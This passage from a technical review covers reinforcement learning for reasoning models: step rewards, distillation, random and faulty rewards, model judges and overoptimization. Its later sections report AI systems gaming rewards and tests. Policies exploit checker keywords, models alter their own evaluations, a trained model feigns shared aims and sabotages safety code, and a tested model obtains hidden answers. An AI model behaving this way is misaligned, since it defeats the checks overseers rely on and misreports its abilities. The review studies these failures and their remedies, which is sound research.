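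A convenient way to vary the prover's strength is to let the policy make K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. With a success rate of p per attempt, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3:

| Attempts K | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

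In tests where the reward guided a search for solutions, K = 4 worked best for most models.

For reinforcement learning, the team trained a verifier to predict a prover's progress and used it to train Google's Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their final accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with an outcome reward model, and they matched the accuracy of outcome-reward training in about a sixth as many iterations. The 2-billion model was the best prover even for the 9-billion policy. A weaker model can help a stronger one this way because it only has to distinguish the stronger model's good steps from its bad ones, rather than act as a teacher to copy.

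The five- to sixfold saving is the best documented for step rewards, and a large improvement on the 1–2% accuracy gains that Setlur and colleagues attribute to earlier automatic methods. It counts only rollouts during reinforcement learning and leaves out the data used to train the verifier, which, as in *Math-Shepherd*, consisted of complete solutions plus several continuations from points along each. The choice of reward also mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded a strong prover's chance of success rather than its progress, the policy learned to restate the question instead of solving it.

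### DeepSeek's objections and later methods

DeepSeek tried step rewards early in its work on R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Judging whether an intermediate step is right is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A learned step grader also leads to reward hacking, and retraining the grader to counter it takes additional resources. The paper adds that these failures don't prove the approach unworkable.

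The first objection is especially strong for long reasoning traces. The solutions in the earlier experiments put each step on its own line, while R1's traces run to thousands of tokens and include false starts that later prove useful. A grader that penalizes every wrong step would discourage exploration as well as careless mistakes.

PRIME, a method from 2025, removes the need for step labels altogether. It trains a second language model alongside the policy, and the reward for token t is

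r_t = β × log(probability under the second model / probability under a reference model),

where β is a constant. The sum of these rewards over a rollout serves as a prediction of whether the answer is right, and training adjusts the second model to improve that prediction. Tokens that are typical of successful rollouts therefore come to have positive rewards. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, PRIME updates this model during reinforcement learning from outcome labels alone and combines its token rewards with the outcome reward.

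*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained this kind of reward model on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each and found that adding step labels brought no further improvement. This is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' finding that an outcome model learned to grade steps without step labels. But these token rewards contain no new facts about the problem. They come from the same right-or-wrong results that GRPO uses, pooled across many rollouts, so any saving must come from assigning credit better.

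*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME works only when the outcome is either right or wrong. Its own method learns rewards for an agent's whole actions by comparing pairs of attempts. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis according to which token-level rewards like PRIME's fit the training data well but often generalize poorly.

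Another problem with adding up step rewards is that errors in the grader's scores add up too. According to the survey, a method called PURE uses the lowest score instead of the sum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the first three each receive 0.1 and the fourth receives nothing. A few steps with undeservedly high scores then can't make up for a bad one.

By 2026, some researchers were trying to limit what a learned grader decides. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that naively relying on such a grader as the main reward is problematic because policies learn to exploit it, and it puts a verifier in control of the grader's scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses no learned grader. The model builds its solution from program components with declared input and output types, and a program checks each step against those types. The check needs no labels, but a step can pass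 and still be wrong. In chess, unusually, a program can judge the quality of every move, and researchers have trained a language model on such graded scores.

### Error messages and criticism

When a program fails a test, the computer usually returns an error message, which ordinary reinforcement learning reduces to a reward of 0. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces SDPO, a method that also uses the message. The model first attempts the problem. Then the same model, with the feedback added to its prompt, recomputes the probabilities for the tokens in that attempt. Training moves the original probabilities towards the new ones.

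Suppose the model's program reads one element past the end of a list, and the error message shows this. The model may have given the faulty token a probability of 0.7 when it wrote the program, but only 0.1 with the message in its prompt. The model learns where the mistake was without any step labels, because training lowers the probability of that token and hardly affects the others, where the two sets of probabilities agree.

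SDPO doesn't need a stronger model, a reward model or a second attempt. Its main extra computation is a forward pass over each rollout with the feedback in the prompt, which raises the arithmetic from about 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token. In tests on science questions, tool use and competitive programming, it needed fewer samples than methods that use only right-or-wrong rewards and ended with higher accuracy. It also beat them when the environment returned only a reward. In that case, it used a successful rollout of the same problem as feedback for the failed ones.

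*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods, reports that this kind of self-distillation needs 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than GRPO and 50 to 100 times less compute. The compute figure also reflects shorter texts and smaller batches, so only part of the reduction comes from the feedback. These figures are second-hand, and experiments elsewhere are much less favorable.

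*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) used models as their own teachers, giving the teacher privileged information such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Across five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models tested on three competition exams, accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms. A possible explanation is that a model shown the solution has little need to check its work or try another approach, so it gives low probabilities to tokens that help when the solution is hidden.

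Error messages don't always help either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to KernelBench, a test of writing fast programs for graphics processors. The feedback included compiler results, error traces and running times. The models averaged 26.3% with this feedback and 30.4% when the self-teacher saw only the task prompt. Scores varied widely between the three repeats, but the version with feedback scored 3 to 5 points lower in each. The paper also found no benefit from feedback with a 120-billion-parameter model. The reward in these tasks already measured speed as well as correctness, so the text may have added little information.

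Written criticism can also guide a second attempt. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers, receives a critique and answers again, and training teaches it to give the improved answer on the first attempt. This lets it learn from solutions it would rarely find unaided, but it must generate two answers for every problem. The method also needs a source of critiques. *MulFeRL* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote up to 1,024 tokens of criticism per response. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, that is about 3,000 bits, compared with at most one from a right-or-wrong reward. Much of this information will be irrelevant or repeat what the model has already learned, and it comes from another company's model, whose training the user did not pay for.

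### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A model can also use written feedback without any change to its parameters. *GEPA* (2025) uses such feedback to improve the instructions in a system's prompts. A language model reads a few rollouts, including the reasoning and any tool output, and writes down what went wrong. It then proposes a revised prompt, which GEPA tests on the task. GEPA keeps several prompts that do well on different examples and combines the lessons from them.

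The paper compares GEPA with GRPO runs of 24,000 rollouts. GEPA improved much more per rollout and reached a substantially higher final score, and a few rollouts were often enough for a large gain. It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer at the time, by 12% on AIME 2025.

This is plausible because the 24,000 rewards, if each is right or wrong, contain at most 24,000 bits, or about as much information as 8,000 tokens of ordinary text by Ord's estimate. A language model that reads a failed rollout and writes a general rule from it can put a fair amount of that information into one paragraph. But GEPA can only bring out what the model can already do when told how, and the longer prompt makes every query use more compute. The comparison therefore supports using GEPA to adapt a finished model to a particular task. It is weaker evidence about training a reasoning model in the first place,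 for which R1-Zero used more than 200 times as many rollouts as these GRPO runs.

### Learning from a teacher's solutions

If a better model exists, a developer can use it as a teacher for a weaker student model. In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes solutions and the developer fine-tunes the student to predict them token by token, as in supervised fine-tuning on human examples. The student gets a target at every token instead of one reward per rollout.

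DeepSeek tested it directly against reinforcement learning. The company trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. It fine-tuned another copy on 800,000 examples produced with R1, with no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
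|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

DAPO, a better reinforcement learning recipe, later raised the same base model to 50% on AIME 2024, but this was still about 23 points below the distilled model.

The advantage is greater for small models. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later run with Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. A distilled Qwen model of the same size scored 55.5%, and even one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

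The weakness of ordinary distillation is that the student learns only from text the teacher wrote. If the student makes a mistake partway through a solution, it may end up in a position the teacher would never have reached, and nothing in its training covers how to recover. More examples help, but they still come from the teacher.

### A teacher that scores the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation corrects this by having the student write the rollouts. The teacher then reads each one and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position. The training objective is the KL divergence between the two models, which at one position is

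sum over all tokens v of p_S(v) × log(p_S(v) / p_T(v)),

where p_S is the student's probability and p_T the teacher's. It is zero where the models agree. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15, to the sum, and training makes the token less likely. The student therefore gets a correction at the exact point where it departs from what the teacher would do, in a situation of its own making. The teacher doesn't need an answer key.

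Alibaba used both kinds of distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from one 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from its teachers' texts:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | |
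| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation raised the AIME 2024 score about 1.5 times as much as reinforcement learning did, using a tenth of the GPU-hours. It also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and 3.4 points on AIME 2025, or one more problem on each 30-problem exam. Reinforcement learning left both shares unchanged.

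The saving comes from needing fewer rollouts, since each one takes more arithmetic than before. An 8-billion-parameter student uses about 64 billion FLOP per token for generation and training, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher uses another 64 billion to score the token. The teacher takes less processor time than its FLOP count suggests, because it can process all the tokens in a finished rollout in parallel. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports 868 seconds per training step with one 4-billion-parameter teacher and 1,043 seconds with three models totaling 16 billion parameters. If scoring time is proportional to size, the single teacher accounted for about 7% of the step. Generating the rollouts took most of the time in both cases.

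Thinking Machines followed the Qwen3 recipe in 2025 and also found that on-policy distillation takes far less compute than reinforcement learning. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that its model reached 70% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 report gives the same GPU-hours but a score of 74.4%, so the hours are probably Alibaba's figures and not a second measurement. They amount to a tenfold reduction relative to reinforcement learning, not the 30x in the headline.

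The company's explanation is that a teacher gives feedback at every token, and Ord and Patel's calculations would suggest the same explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that this feedback makes it easier to reuse a small set of problems, because the student learns the teacher's probabilities instead of memorizing final answers. The advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since Tan and colleagues could repeat problems up to 25 times in ordinary reinforcement learning without a significant loss of performance.

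### Who pays for the teacher

The 1,800 GPU-hours and the figure for fine-tuning on R1's solutions both exclude the compute used to train the teachers. Developing R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on top of pretraining its base model. Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's two teachers, has four times as many parameters as the student in the comparison. Pretraining it on all 36 trillion tokens of Alibaba's dataset would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice as much as pretraining DeepSeek-V3.

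A company that wants a range of models can spread this cost over all of them, and Alibaba trained six smaller Qwen3 models this way. An outside developer can use a published teacher for free. But the company with the best model has no better one to copy, and DeepSeek concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Developers also use distillation to combine the results of several reinforcement learning runs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers, each developed for its own field, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The student is the company's flagship model, so the teachers need not be larger or better overall, but developers still have to train each one.

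Two papers from 2026 try to use a teacher for more than imitation. *Learning beyond Teacher* compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before its own reinforcement learning, and pushes the student further in the direction of the difference. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* takes the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning and uses it to guide an 8-billion-parameter model. The developer can then run reinforcement learning on the smaller model instead of the larger one.

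## Rewards that are wrong, judged by a model or exploited

All the methods above depend on a reward or a teacher that can distinguish better rollouts from worse ones. In 2025, however, researchers found that some models improve at mathematics even when the reward is random. This makes it harder to know what an accurate reward contributes, and it casts doubt on several claims of gains achieved with few resources.

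### Training on a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. From run to run, they changed only the rule that gave a rollout a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After 300 steps, its score had risen by these amounts:

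| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The most common answer, only on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about the rollout, produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The effect was mostly confined to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models barely improved with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. OLMo models improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers.

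The effect of the rewards also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Why random rewards can help

Part of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before RL training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output because it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

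Shao and colleagues produced much of this effect without training by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code is only part of the explanation. When the team withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the reward for a boxed answer stopped helping, while the reward for wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500.

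A reward decided by a coin toss is as likely to give a rollout a positive advantage as a negative one, so it is less obvious how it can strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on changes in a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.01 has limits of 0.008 and 0.012. Above 0.012, only negative advantages still count, so the update pushes the probability back down. Below 0.008, the update pushes it back up. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall below its lower limit of 0.72 but cannot exceed its upper limit of 1.08. The limit can therefore only push its probability up, so tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

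When the team removed the limit, random rewards brought no reliable gain over 650 steps, although individual runs improved or worsened by chance. This explanation is disputed. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty rewards. One of these studies argues that the bias is too small to provide a learning signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

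#### Test problems in the training data

Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen the MATH-500 problems in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it only the first 60% of each problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math completed none of the problems correctly and gave the right answer to 2%.

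The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer soon made the model worse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen models retrieve memorized answers. Their experiment doesn't fully separate memory from habit, because a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long arithmetic. Memory and habit may also both come from the pretraining text, which Shao and colleagues suspect contained many mathematics problems solved with code. The model stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem change, but stops writing code when the problem is told as a different story. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that a newer model, Qwen3-8B, also improves with incorrect rewards but shows weaker signs of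 memorization.

#### The wrong prompt

Much of the gain from random rewards may come from undoing the effects of an unsuitable prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt template and 69.0% with the bare question. *Spurious Rewards* reported that the model reached 70.8% after training with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones. The two teams' test conditions differed somewhat, but most of the gain from random rewards seems to have been available without training. Against the 69.0% baseline, correct rewards added about 10 points rather than 29. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the score by 19.4 points.

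### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score. The average scores over six mathematics tests were also nearly equal, at 35.7% for the single problem and 35.9% for the larger set.

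Another problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly every step, and the answer key gave 12.8 instead of the correct 12.7. Training on most of the problems the team tried raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems on which the model hardly ever earned a reward.

Training on a single problem can still take a lot of compute. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with 8 rollouts each, so 2,000 steps produced about 2 million rollouts. That is more than a third as many as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, although the model was much smaller and the answers much shorter. Before step 100, the model was already solving the training problem almost every time, but in one run its average test score rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. With 1,024 rollouts per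 step, even a 99% success rate leaves about ten failures per step to learn from.

The gain may not all come from better reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute much of it, with one problem or with the full set, to correcting the format of answers, although they found that some problems taught the model more than that. Training with no reward, only a term that encourages varied output, raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 for training on the single problem. Liu and colleagues got 61.8% from the same model before this training by giving it only the question.

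They also report substantial gains for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. *Spurious Rewards* tested the method on ten models and found that it worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one specially constructed problem can work better than larger training sets in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics.

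#### What this means for cheap gains

The compute used for reinforcement learning can understate the total needed to train a model to reason. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or 216 GPU-hours, and raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 43.3% with the same prompt template. The same method produced minimal gains on Llama 3.2 3B, but further pretraining on mathematics made reinforcement learning much more effective. The 216 GPU-hours therefore cover only the last part of the training behind the Qwen result.

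Many results on training with little compute need the same caution. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen. The gain from training only 13 parameters also came from a Qwen2.5 model. A convincing test would measure the untrained model with its best prompt, include a run with random rewards, use problems written after pretraining, and repeat the experiment on another model family.

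### Long wrong answers

The formula for the update can favor long answers even when the reward ignores length. GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group. With an advantage of A_i and a length of L_i tokens, each token in rollout i therefore has a weight of

A_i / L_i.

In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.00058 if the rollout is 1,000 tokens long and −0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long, so the update discourages each token in the longer rollout only a tenth as strongly. Among correct rollouts, the update encourages each token more strongly in the shorter ones. When a model is often wrong, this weighting therefore favors longer responses.

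Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's own formula doesn't contain it. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of each rollout's length. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary GRPO kept making answers longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy. Part of the growth in R1-Zero's answers may therefore have come from GRPO's averaging instead of better reasoning. Answers still grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was improving, so the bias from averaging is probably not the whole cause. Longer rollouts make accuracy rise more slowly with compute, so removing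 the bias should also reduce the compute needed for training.

#### Length penalties

A developer can also subtract a small penalty from the reward for each token, but in GRPO this can push the model toward short answers as strongly as toward correct ones. Suppose all eight rollouts for an easy problem are correct, and the penalty leaves four short ones with a reward of 0.98 and four long ones with 0.92. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.95, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.03, so the short rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Correct and incorrect rollouts get the same advantages when half the answers in a group are wrong.

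Penalizing every rollout rewards the model for giving up quickly on problems it never solves. Penalizing only correct rollouts avoids this, and not dividing by the standard deviation prevents a small penalty from being amplified.

Some evidence suggests that length-based rewards can improve accuracy. *RPO* (2026) trained two distilled Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on partial reasoning traces. The method was more accurate than GRPO and DAPO when it used a length-based reward compared within each group, but accuracy could fall without that reward. The experiment limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so it is weak evidence about the long traces of current models. Meta's Muse Spark is better evidence that a large model can stay accurate under a length penalty, but Meta published no comparison run without the penalty.

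Cutting off long answers is a cruder method. If the developer gives every unfinished rollout a reward of 0, the update also discourages good reasoning that reached the length limit.

### When the checker is wrong

A program that checks answers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. It may reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that could lose an exponent while reading an answer. Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because no test covers the case that fails.

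Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate f and rejects right ones at a rate m. A right answer earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. GRPO learns from the difference:

J = 1 − f − m.

On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J (1 minus the two error rates) was 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. At J = 0 the reward is no better than chance, and below 0 training favors wrong answers.

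Random errors mostly slow learning. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training problems, leaving J at 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But this is another result from a Qwen model on a test it may have memorized, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the problems. If the amount of training is fixed, slower learning can also lower the final score.

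Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do far more damage. In one controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. The policy learned to include the keyword, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the keyword worked only half the time, the policy didn't adopt it, because the expected benefit was too small. A checker's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training, which depends more on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it.

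### Tasks without an answer key

A program can't grade medical advice or essays by comparing them with a single correct answer. Developers can instead write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model, the judge, check which criteria a response meets. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets the first and last, the reward is 7/10.

A generative judge writes an assessment before giving its verdict, while a discriminative judge outputs only a score. Writing an assessment does not make a judge harder to fool. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, simple patterns fooled generative judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative judges were robust to them. Using several judges has limited benefit because they make similar mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

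Rubrics can train useful policies, but the results depend on who writes and applies them. On HealthBench, a test of medical responses, a policy trained with rubrics scored 35.9 when the rubrics were written with reference answers and 32.0 when they were written without them. In another medical experiment, a weak judge increasingly credited responses for criteria they did not meet. The share of newly credited criteria that were unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share did not grow this way. Even so, judges who compared whole responses without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, because the policy had learned to satisfy criteria that did not capture everything that makes a response good.

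#### What judging costs

A judge as large as the policy adds 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads, or 25% of the roughly 8 FLOP used for generation and training. Rereading the response for each of 20 criteria raises this to 40 FLOP, about five times the compute for generation and training. The developer can avoid most of this added compute by storing the judge's calculations for the response and reusing them for every criterion. A generative judge must also write its assessment token by token, which uses processors inefficiently.

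Model judges added moderately to training time in systems that used them sparingly. One system in Gupta and Joshi's review applies rules first and then a model, which added 25.7% to training time and 2.3 points to accuracy. Another uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters only when the rules reject an answer, which added 6% to the time per step and 2.6 to 2.8 points. A more accurate checker does not necessarily lead to a much better trained model. One checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based program but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

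When a reference answer exists but its wording can vary, a developer can use the policy's own probability of producing that answer as the reward, instead of a judge's score. This avoids a judge's false approvals but may give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently.

#### A verifier for proofs, and a check on the verifier

A final answer is also a poor reward for mathematical proofs, since a proof can reach the right conclusion through a false step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) introduced a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and grades them. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to find problems in a proof. Because a verifier can correctly give a flawed proof a low grade while reporting a fault that isn't there, a second check, called meta-verification, examines whether the reported problems are real. This greatly reduced invented faults.

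The proof writer's reward depends on proof quality, and training also encourages it to find and fix problems in its proof before submitting it. As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to grade. DeepSeek then uses more compute on verification to label these proofs without human annotation, and trains a better verifier on the labels.

The model did well on competition mathematics. Its rewards take a lot of compute, because one proof can require several written assessments and further checks of those assessments, instead of a comparison with an answer key. The added compute makes it possible to check each step of a proof on problems where an answer key is no use. But the verifier and the meta-verification are both learned, so they can make the same mistakes. A formal proof checker avoids that risk if someone has translated the problem correctly into formal language.

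### The over-optimization law

Gao and colleagues measured the exploitation of learned rewards before reasoning models existed, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters because human judgements are expensive. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's labels, then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score showed whether the responses were getting better as training optimized the proxy score.

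At first both scores rose. With further optimization, the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d, the distance training has moved the policy, is the square root of its KL divergence from the original. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, is zero, which gives d = e^(α/β − 1), with log as the natural logarithm. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and the gold score there is 1.8. At d = 12.2, a KL divergence of about 148, the score is back to zero and the policy is no better than before training. The second distance is always e (about 2.7) times the first, whatever the constants, so a developer who continues to 7.4 times the best KL divergence loses the entire gain.

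The 2022 experiments also varied the amount of preference data but did not find as clean a rule for it as for proxy size, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the law's formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. In those methods, correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

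The usual safeguard was a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate. Liu and colleagues omit it for mathematics because a rule-based checker doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. That reasoning doesn't hold when the judge is a language model. Training with such a judge can also fail much more abruptly than the smooth curve suggests. In one experiment on MATH, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps, into giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

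### Reward hacking in programming and agents

Programming tasks offer more ways to cheat, because the model may be able to affect the test as well as the answer. In Gupta and Joshi's review, one attacker program was tried on sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular software engineering test, and for 28.5% of them it found a known-wrong solution that passed the tests. In an experiment where a small Microsoft model could alter its own evaluation, it ended up cheating in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of problems honestly.

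A model is more likely to cheat when it rarely succeeds without cheating. Cheating can also pass from one model to another through distillation. One study fine-tuned six models on reasoning traces, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines whether reward hacking leads to misbehavior in other situations. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments where they knew cheating would work. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to earning the reward. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated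 with malicious requests and sabotaged code for safety research. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in conversations but left problems in agentic tasks. Because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose vulnerable environments, the study shows that reward hacking can lead to broader misbehavior but doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training.

Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with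 the same agent software. In some cases it obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The scoring rule changed the estimate at least 24-fold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other tests and the long-term trend that the model's software abilities were not far beyond its competitors'. Because METR tested the finished model, any link between the cheating and rewards in training is an inference. METR adds that prompts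 and task wording can affect how often the model cheats.

Reward exploits can also distort scaling curves. If a developer tests a model on new problems but uses the checker from training, an exploit that works on both the training and test problems will look like a gain from more compute.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to repair the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that better protecting the graders that score agents cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. In another project, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 in total. Most of this evidence comes from testing finished models rather than training new ones.

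Developers can also train a judge to resist the tricks that have fooled it. In one set of ten runs, this training reduced the average number of false approvals from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found inputs that the improved judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Developers may therefore have to repeat the process as the policy changes.

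Using a trusted checker occasionally takes more resources and only partly works. In the controlled arithmetic experiments, using one every ten steps let stalled policies recover. Preventing complete collapse required a trusted check every two steps, and the policy still produced the keyword that fooled the faulty checker.

A different approach is to check the model's internal calculations for signs of a known shortcut and lower the advantage of rollouts that show them. For the Microsoft model that cheated in 99.9% of rollouts, this reduced the rate to 24.9% and raised honest success from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to those calculations, and the researchers tested it on only one kind of exploit. Only seven of the 58 studies tested any defense against exploitable false approvals during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

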